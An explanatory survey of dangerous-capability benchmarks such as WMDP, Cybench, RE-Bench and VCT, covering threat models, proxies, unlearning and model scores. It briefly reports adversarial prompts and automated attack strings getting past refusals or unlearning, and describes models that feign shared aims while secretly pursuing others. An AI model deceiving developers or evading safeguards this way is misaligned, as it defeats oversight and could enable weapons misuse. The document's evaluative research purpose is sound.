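# Benchmarks for Dangerous AI Capabilities: WMDP, Cybench, RE-Bench, MLAgentBench and What Each Measures

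## What these benchmarks are and why they exist

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that researchers can compare AI models. Dangerous-capability benchmarks measure abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to using such measurements when deciding what safeguards a model needs. Four such benchmarks recur in the research literature. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and MLAgentBench and RE-Bench consist of machine-learning problems like those AI researchers work on.

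A dangerous-capability benchmark differs from an ordinary one in being based on a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI system could help. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the making of a biological weapon as a sequence of steps from the idea through design, building and testing to release, and its questions test knowledge relevant to parts of that sequence. The individual questions in the two kinds of benchmark can look alike. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for dangerous-capability testing, lists GPQA, a general test of expert-level scientific knowledge, beside WMDP as a source of proxy questions.

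OpenAI similarly requires each category of harm it tracks to have an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm, according to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That assessment gives the company only 25% for outside validation, because an internal group alone approves the threat models. If a threat model is wrong about how harm would happen, a benchmark built on it will measure the wrong thing, even if its scores are precise.

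A model's ability to cause harm is also separate from its willingness to help someone do so. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the rate at which adversarial prompts get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 2.9% per attempt. This rate measures how well the model's refusals hold, while dangerous-capability benchmarks are meant to estimate how useful its help would be once they fail.

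### The three domains

The common threat models among major AI developers concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Researchers usually group chemical weapons with biological ones.

Much of the worry about biological and chemical weapons is about people who lack training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a test of whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, because such help could lower the technical barriers for an attacker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. They also say it is still hard to judge how much material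 barriers hold novices back.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions.

AI research differs from the other dangerous capabilities because its danger is indirect. A model that makes a training script run faster harms nobody directly, and developers are the people who most want models to have this skill. But a model that can do AI research can help build its successors, so every other capability, including the hazardous ones, could improve faster while tests, safeguards and laws improve no faster than before. Bengio and colleagues name AI systems speeding up AI research as one way progress could "accelerate dramatically" before 2030. Evidence about risks already arrives more slowly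 than new capabilities do, and acceleration would widen that gap.

Another concern is keeping control of AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes, as part of the risk of uncontrolled AI research and development, models that appear to share their developers' aims during development while secretly pursuing others. A model like that with a researcher's skills could shape the models that come after it.

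These arguments have more steps than the argument about weapons. A sceptic can accept every score on an AI-research benchmark and still doubt that faster research leads to catastrophe, or that skill on test problems speeds up real laboratories. The evaluation group METR has addressed the second doubt more directly by publishing an independent assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

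### Why the tests use proxies

Researchers cannot responsibly let someone try to build a weapon with a model's help, though that would be the most direct test of whether the model can help. They rely instead on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they cannot or should not test directly.

In biology and chemistry, the test questions themselves can be hazardous. Li and colleagues argue that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make attackers more capable, so they collected questions about knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publication. In computer security, the danger comes from carrying out the attack, which harms the owner if the system is live. Cybench avoids this by using capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises in which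 the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden string, called the flag.

AI research needs proxies for a more mundane reason. Real projects can occupy teams for months, but benchmark tasks have to fit into hours. METR states in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, that it designed all its tasks to be easier than real autonomous cybercrime or the real automation of AI research. Kwa and colleagues, also at METR, list some of the simplifications. A program computes every score, which rules out work whose quality only a person could judge. The environment mostly doesn't change unless the model acts on it, no rival or colleague interferes, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.

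Because these benchmarks test something narrower or easier than the real dangerous capability, a low score is better evidence that a model lacks the capability than a high score is that the model has it. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. METR similarly says that failure on its tasks is a good sign that a model lacks dangerous autonomous abilities, but success does not establish that it has them.

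Even clearing a model this way assumes that skill on the proxy goes together with skill on the real task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for dissimilar ones. They give an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of an acceptable standard, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. That bar is modest, and predicting performance on the catastrophic task from performance on safe ones is still an extrapolation.

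### Questions, agent tasks and trials with people

The simplest benchmarks, such as WMDP, are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. A program compares the model's answers with a key, and the score is the percentage correct. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't show whether a model can use what it knows.

Some benchmarks test agents, which are language models set up to take actions, such as running commands, and react to the results. In the set-up that Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built for *Cybench*, the agent sends a command to a Linux machine, reads the output, adds it to a running memory and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns.

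The scaffold is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory and a loop of action and observation. Scaffolds can be elaborate. Triframe, which METR used, has the model write a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rate each of the six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. When METR moved DeepSeek-V3 from an earlier scaffold to Triframe, the model's results improved significantly. METR could not say how capable the model would be with much more elicitation. An agent's score therefore depends on its scaffold and budget as well as the model, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence of safety.

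Trials with people address the question behind most misuse threat models, which is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions. Some participants work without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, others work with the model, and the model also attempts the task alone. The last condition catches cases in which the person merely passes on the model's answer. They then define uplift as a ratio,

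U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it).

Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine and 20 of 100 complete it with a model. The ratio U is then 2. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for the closest scrutiny. The ratio hides the starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give U = 5, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

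*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly concern uplift to non-experts (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In its proposed design, some participants draft plans with the model and others without it, and subject experts grade the plans. Such a study is still a proxy, because it measures the quality of written plans and not the ability to build a weapon.

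Large trials also take months, during which new models appear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, and reserving human trials for spot checks and cases where the forecast is alarming. The idea is sensible, but fitting the regression requires data from good trials, and they acknowledge that existing trials have small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

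### Reading a score

A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score or time people achieve on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who is tested. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a model could be much faster than the contractors and still slower than the staff. A human baseline compares people with the model, whereas uplift concerns what people can do with the model's help.

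Benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, a Stanford tabulation of METR's published runs, lists a pass rate of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.62 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which leaves later models almost no room to improve on that measure. Saturation is a particular problem for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities because it is low scores that provide reassurance. Once every strong model passes, the benchmark can no longer help show that any of them is safe, and a high score was never good evidence that a model is dangerous.

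Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. METR checked for it by giving DeepSeek-V3 the public GPQA questions, reworded versions of them, and 18 unreleased GPQA questions. A model that had memorised the public set should have done worse on the other two. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on the reworded questions and around 10% better on the unreleased ones, so memorisation was an unlikely explanation for its results. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent contamination, but this means outsiders cannot inspect them.

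### The four benchmarks side by side

The stated purposes of WMDP and Cybench both include assessing risk. Zhang and colleagues also intended Cybench to be useful to defenders, who could use the skills it tests to find and repair weaknesses. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024, and METR uses it to judge whether a model could significantly accelerate AI progress.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) presented the benchmark as a test of whether agents could carry out machine-learning experiments effectively, not as a measure of risk. Its tasks are not hazardous, so it counts as a dangerous-capability benchmark only for those who accept the argument about accelerating AI research. A run succeeds if it improves on the average performance of the supplied starter code by more than 10%, according to the project's description, reproduced on the *MLAgentBench*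 page of the software index Ecosyste.ms. Because the comparison is with starter code, a success rate on MLAgentBench does not show how a model compares with a human researcher.

| Benchmark | Year and authors | Domain | Items | Unit of score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 2024, Li and colleagues | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack | 4,157 four-choice questions, as first released | Percentage correct (guessing gives about 25%) | None in the scoring |
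| Cybench | 2024, Zhang and colleagues | Cyberattack | 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions | Solved or not, per task; partial credit when testers split a task into steps | First solve time: how long the first human team took in competition |
| MLAgentBench | 2023 (preprint), 2024 (published), Huang and colleagues | AI research | 13 machine-learning tasks for agents | Percentage of runs that beat the starter code by more than 10% | None; the comparison is with starter code |
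| RE-Bench | 2024, Wijk and colleagues | AI research | 7 open-ended research-engineering tasks for agents | Scale on which 0 is the starting code and 1 an expert's reference solution | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts |

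## WMDP and the testing of hazardous knowledge

Before the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, AI developers tested for hazardous knowledge mostly in private, by hand and on a few specific scenarios. Li and colleagues argued that outside researchers could not study or improve private tests, and that a model that failed on a few scenarios might still help with others. They wanted a broad, public test that a program could score. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and development cost more than $200,000.

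### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues began with a threat model for each domain and looked for questions that an attacker might run into along the way. The biology questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications), bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. They focus mainly on pathogens that can spread from person to person, because Li and colleagues believe these pose most of the new risk from biotechnology.

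The cyber threat model has four stages: reconnaissance, finding a weakness and preparing a tool to exploit it, the attack itself, and keeping control of the machine without anyone noticing. The chemistry categories run from general knowledge and procurement through synthesis and purification to deployment.

Coverage of these stages is uneven. Of the 2,225 cyber questions in the first version, 1,455 deal with finding weaknesses and preparing tools, and only 21 with reconnaissance. Li and colleagues deliberately emphasized the former stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack and they thought models could help considerably with it. In biology, they limited questions about how an attacker might release a pandemic agent because the subject was too sensitive. A WMDP score therefore weights each step by its number of questions, which may have little to do with how much the step matters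 to an attacker.

WMDP's questions cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge. In biology, research on enhancing pathogens comes before the development of new viruses, so a model that knows nothing about the first probably knows little about the second. Chemistry topics such as procurement range from harmless to very hazardous, and the questions stay near the boundary. In computer security, many questions test knowledge of individual components of a cyberweapon, since an attacker needs to understand each of them. The questions also favour offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge such as biosafety, because WMDP's developers expected researchers to use it as a guide to what a model should forget, and models should retain knowledge of biosafety.

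At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. In a separate sensitivity review, domain experts flagged questions that seemed too revealing, and the team dropped those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged every question in those domains. Outside lawyers then helped assess the dataset against US export controls. Li and colleagues still concede that a public list of topics could guide someone with bad intentions.

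WMDP exists in two sizes. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cyber and 412 on chemistry. Researchers now use a set of 3,668, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) divides into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber and 408 on chemistry. *RippleBench* (2025), which builds on the biology questions, also reports 1,273 of them. The smaller set has 247 fewer biology questions and 238 fewer cyber questions, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may not be on quite the same test.

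### How a model gets its score

The scoring program gives the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then one question, its four options and the word "Answer". It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. The model sees no worked examples and writes no explanation. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score, so Li and colleagues used a standard public testing program so that others would use the same wording.

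A model that picks letters at random gets about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k, with the score in percent, gives

k = (score − 25) / 75.

Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cyber, which become 54% and 24% after a correction for guessing. The correction makes low scores easier to interpret, but it rests on the crude assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two wrong options, or spot the right one by its wording, gains points that the formula counts as knowledge.

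### Removing the knowledge

WMDP is also used to test machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Unlearning is attractive because adversarial prompts can get past a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge the model lacks. Before WMDP, researchers had no public way to measure whether they had removed hazardous knowledge. With it, they could try to lower a model's WMDP score to 25% without changing its other scores.

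Li and colleagues also developed a method for retraining a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text moves towards that of a novice, while its activity on ordinary text stays close to what it was. They called the method CUT in the version of the paper with 4,157 questions and RMU in later versions. The training text consisted of biology papers and of computer-security material from the code-sharing site GitHub, and did not include the WMDP questions.

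The table gives results in percent for Zephyr-7B and a larger open model, Yi-34B. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
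| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

WMDP scores fell almost to chance, while the MMLU average fell by only a few points. Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, left the biology score at 59.5% and lowered MMLU to 45.2%.

The MMLU average hides large losses in individual subjects, though. Zephyr-7B ended up below chance on virology, and Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security. Students and defenders need these ordinary subjects, but the test covers 57 subjects, so large losses in two of them barely change the average. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that developers could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted researchers. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.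 They think biology is the best candidate for unlearning, since some knowledge there, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use. In computer security, attackers and defenders mostly need the same knowledge.

*RippleBench* measures this damage more finely. Its software extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each topic, ranked the articles by distance from the topic, and generated about 353,000 new questions. Researchers can compare a model before and after unlearning at each distance to see how far the losses spread.

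It is harder to show that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden. Li and colleagues tried to recover it in three ways. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply, succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. They tried this attack on only one prompt per domain. The third method, further training on computer-security text, restored the cyber score, so anyone who can download and retrain a model can undo the unlearning.

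Researchers were still using WMDP to test unlearning in 2026. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it as one of three tests for a new method. They argue that existing methods for deleting knowledge mostly make particular answers less likely, and that because knowledge in a language model is entangled, these methods remove it incompletely or remove the wrong knowledge. They also argue that methods that detect a forbidden topic and refuse leave the knowledge intact, so later attacks could still extract it.

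Another approach is to keep hazardous text out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents on dual-use biology. Both versions of the filter removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models knew less of the WMDP biology material, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on related biology papers, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. This result is much stronger than the one Li and colleagues got for unlearning, but filtering can't help with a model that already exists.

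### The test on withheld questions

All of this assumes that the public questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with a private set of 122 biology questions, which they had removed as too sensitive while writing the benchmark. They gave these questions to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning. In each case, accuracy on the private set was similar to accuracy on the public one, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

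Few benchmarks come with a check of this kind, but the comparison is very small, with only four pairs of scores from two models. After unlearning, both models scored near chance, where almost any two sets of hard questions would give similar scores. With 122 questions, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so a noticeable difference between the private and public scores could go undetected.

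The fall in scores on both the public and private sets after unlearning is also weak evidence that the public questions track dangerous knowledge in particular. The same procedure reduced both models to about chance on MMLU virology, which is not hazardous. If it removed knowledge of introductory virology, it would presumably have lowered scores on most sets of virology questions, public or private, dangerous or not. The fall therefore shows mainly that the two sets share a subject. The two sets were also written through the same process and in the same format, so any quirk in how the writers phrased right answers could appear in both.

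A more convincing test would compare how well WMDP and a general biology exam predict the private score across dozens of models. If WMDP predicted it no better than the exam, the benchmark would be measuring how much biology a model knows. That might still be useful, but it would not justify calling the benchmark a proxy for weapons of mass destruction.

Even a perfect match between the two sets would only show that models which answer the public questions also answer the sensitive ones. No one in the experiment used a model to do anything, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as evidence that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use.

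### What low and high scores support

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous. Both claims need some qualification.

WMDP tests what a model remembers, but a model can also use information it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with a low WMDP score could therefore still help someone who supplies the documents or connects it to a search tool.

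O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little in this situation, because the person could use the search tool directly. That is right if the hard part is finding the text. But *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay arguing that models are already lowering barriers in virology, describes the literature as largely indecipherable to people outside the field. If so, the valuable part is explaining the text, which a model might still do with no hazardous facts in memory.

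The meaning of a low score also depends on how it came about. It is fairly good evidence of ignorance if a small model never learned the material, but a model with the same low score after unlearning may still retain the material in some recoverable form, as the retraining experiment showed for cyber.

Many people object that materials and equipment, rather than knowledge, are the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. Li and colleagues answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen the material constraints, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around those constraints, and that knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if every other barrier stays in place. These are decent reasons to measure knowledge, but nobody has worked out how much the risk rises when a score goes from 60% to 80%.

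Li and colleagues therefore propose only that a score above some threshold should trigger a fuller evaluation, for instance one in which biosecurity experts try to get harmful help out of the model.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

An AI Frontiers essay gives a baseline of 60% for human experts on WMDP, compared with about 87% for OpenAI's o1 model. The essay does not specify how many experts took the test or whether they could look things up. Expertise in these fields is narrow, and a virologist may know little about bacterial toxins and nothing about reverse engineering. A model that scores above the expert average has broader knowledge than a typical expert, but it may not know more than specialists do about their own subjects.

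The AI company xAI has published scores for all three domains. The later rows below come from its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

| Model | Scores published | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2024, Li and colleagues | 65.5 | 42.9 | 44.2 |
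| Yi-34B | 2024, Li and colleagues | 76.3 | 45.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2024, Li and colleagues | 81.6 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025, xAI | 87 | 79 | 83 |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026, xAI | 90.9 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026, xAI | 90.0 | 90.1 | 85.3 |

Biology scores were already high when the benchmark came out, and they have risen only eight or nine points since GPT-4. Li and colleagues offer a likely reason for the high initial scores. They drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a sentence does as well on such a question as one that understands it. Cyber and chemistry scores had much more room to improve. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's cyber score corresponds to knowing about 36% of the answers, and Grok 4.6's to about 87%.

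Differences between the newest models mean little in biology and chemistry. On the current question set, sampling error near the top of the scale is about 1.6 points for biology and 3.4 for chemistry, so the small declines from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 may be noise. The seven-point rise in cyber is too large for sampling error to explain.

In the 2025 card, xAI says that a high score on its tests of dual-use knowledge shows greater capability and "not necessarily increased risk". A year later, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, and inferred that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. That inference does not cover untrained people, who are central to most biological threat models.

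With scores this high, WMDP no longer works well as a trigger for closer testing. Any threshold low enough to have flagged GPT-4 on biology would also flag o1 and every Grok model in the table. Because WMDP concentrates on theory, developers have added harder biology tests about practical laboratory work. WMDP remains informative for small models and for research on unlearning and filtering, where the relevant scores are well below the maximum.

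### Answering without the question

Test-takers can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from its options, and WMDP shares this weakness. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, where chance would give 25%. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. The study's small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 possible orderings of the options. It still did so for 39 of them when the researchers deleted the question text.

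O'Brien and colleagues audited the biology set more thoroughly. They found that always choosing the longest option scored 46%. When they gave three models the answer options without the questions, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, and it is unlikely to have memorised the questions because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP's release.

All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared about 180. The excess suggests that some questions are easy for different models to guess. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and recommend the other 868 as a more robust subset. On those, the three models' scores from the options alone work out to between 27% and 34%, close to chance.

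The evidence for the cyber questions is much thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 cyber questions to see why unlearning held on some and failed on others. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where an attack raised the model's accuracy, compared with one of the other seven (14%). This fits the pattern in biology but could easily be chance.

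Some researchers dispute that answering correctly without seeing the question is always a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three general benchmarks, not including WMDP, and all 12 beat chance. The researchers read 180 of the models' reasoning traces and sorted them by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking the odd number out. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or inferred the missing question. On the easiest benchmark, the models' guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly.

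A student who can do that knows the subject. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as soft evidence. They also found that on the hardest of the three benchmarks, some models that were not allowed to reason first did nearly as well without the question as with it. WMDP's questions are specialised too, so this result is a reason not to take its scores at face value.

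O'Brien and colleagues' figures suggest that both accounts are partly right about WMDP. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions, while the model with the strongest filter, which had seen far less dual-use biology, scored 49%. Guessing from style alone should have worked about equally well for both, so much of the 24-point gap probably comes from knowledge. But the filtered model scored far above chance and well above its 35% on the robust subset, which suggests that it also used cues that require little knowledge. Dropping all 405 questions therefore also discards some good questions.

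A later toolkit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), tries to tell the two apart. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and cannot reconstruct what it asked. Balepur and colleagues applied it to 12 benchmarks, but not to WMDP. Running the same analysis on WMDP's 405 guessable questions would be useful and take little work.

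The cues matter most for low scores. Nobody gets 90% by always choosing the longest option, so Grok 4.6 must know a great deal of the material. O'Brien and colleagues' most heavily filtered model scored 40% on the full biology set, but a person who knew no biology could have beaten it by always picking the longest option. Its score therefore doesn't show partial knowledge, even though it is above the 25% expected from random guessing. Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% after unlearning, which is lower than a novice with some exam sense would score, so the procedure may have disrupted the model's handling of biology text in general as well as removing facts.

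One remedy is to hide the options from the model. O'Brien and colleagues adapted 1,076 of the biology questions so that the program scores each answer separately, using the probability the model assigns to it after the question, adjusted for length. The model cannot compare options and has to rely on the question. The filtered models' accuracy fell to chance on this version.

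## Biology benchmarks beyond WMDP and trials with people

WMDP mostly tests recall, but someone trying to make a pathogen would also have to get experiments to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats laboratory skill as one of the main bottlenecks for novices, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). Two other biology benchmarks come closer to this kind of work: LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

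### From general laboratory work to virology

LAB-Bench is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about the ordinary work of a biology researcher, such as interpreting figures, handling DNA sequences and planning procedures. Developers usually run only parts of it. In the ProtocolQA part, the question writers inserted mistakes into published laboratory procedures and described the failed results, and the model has to choose the correction. FutureHouse created LAB-Bench to find out whether models could be useful research assistants. As Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, FutureHouse did not set out to measure risky abilities.

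VCT is narrower and closer to a threat model. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments that use methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material, and it left out general molecular biology to keep the test specific. The writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet.

Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Guessing therefore scores much lower than the 25% it would score on WMDP.

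SecureBio also gave the questions to 36 virologists with internet access, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a virologist can know far more than a fifth of the subject and still get a score this low. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, and a question has five statements. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Someone who judged each statement correctly 89% of the time would get about 56% of such questions right, so a moderate difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in scores.

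### What models score in 2026

The leading models now score more than twice the expert average on VCT. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from mid-2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own tests in September. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in biological ability.

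This human comparison is more informative than WMDP's expert baseline because the virologists answered questions in their own fields. But many took only part of the test, so individual experts' scores are noisy.

Scores in different reports may also come from different versions of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes VCT as having 279 questions and uses only those without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists two versions of SecureBio's virology questions, one with a single right option and one in which several statements can be true. Guessing works much better on the single-answer version, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

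SecureBio has built three companion tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, with 68% on World-Class Bio. But SecureBio's scientists found that the model still needed human input on research tasks because its judgement and perspective were limited.

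OpenAI runs VCT alongside three other tests of practical knowledge. The thresholds in the table are the scores of experts at about the 80th percentile, except on the tacit-knowledge test. There, the threshold is the score from giving the most common expert answer to each question. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions | Format | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
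|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | Select all true statements | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, without the options | 108 | Short answer | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Four choices | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Short answer | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The last column counts every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI uses this score as an upper bound on the model's ability. It matters most on the tacit-knowledge test, where the two scores fall on either side of the threshold. The model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. If it knew the answers to those 16 as often as it did for the other 44, its score would be about 86%, still above the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused even more often in SecureBio's testing, declining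 to answer over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

GPT-6 Astra's weakest result relative to experts is on ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg already regarded LAB-Bench as largely saturated in mid-2025, but OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA removes the answer options, and this much newer model still falls short of the stronger PhD scientists on it. The options probably made the original questions much easier. The expert thresholds are imprecise, since OpenAI tested 19 scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three scores.

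### Epoch AI's audit of the tests

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight developers tested for biological risk as of June 2025. The eight were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP.

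They considered VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to working with animal viruses. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and they doubted that the errors its writers planted in procedures resemble the ones people make in practice. An attacker could also look up the correct published procedure, so it is unclear how much the model's correction would help.

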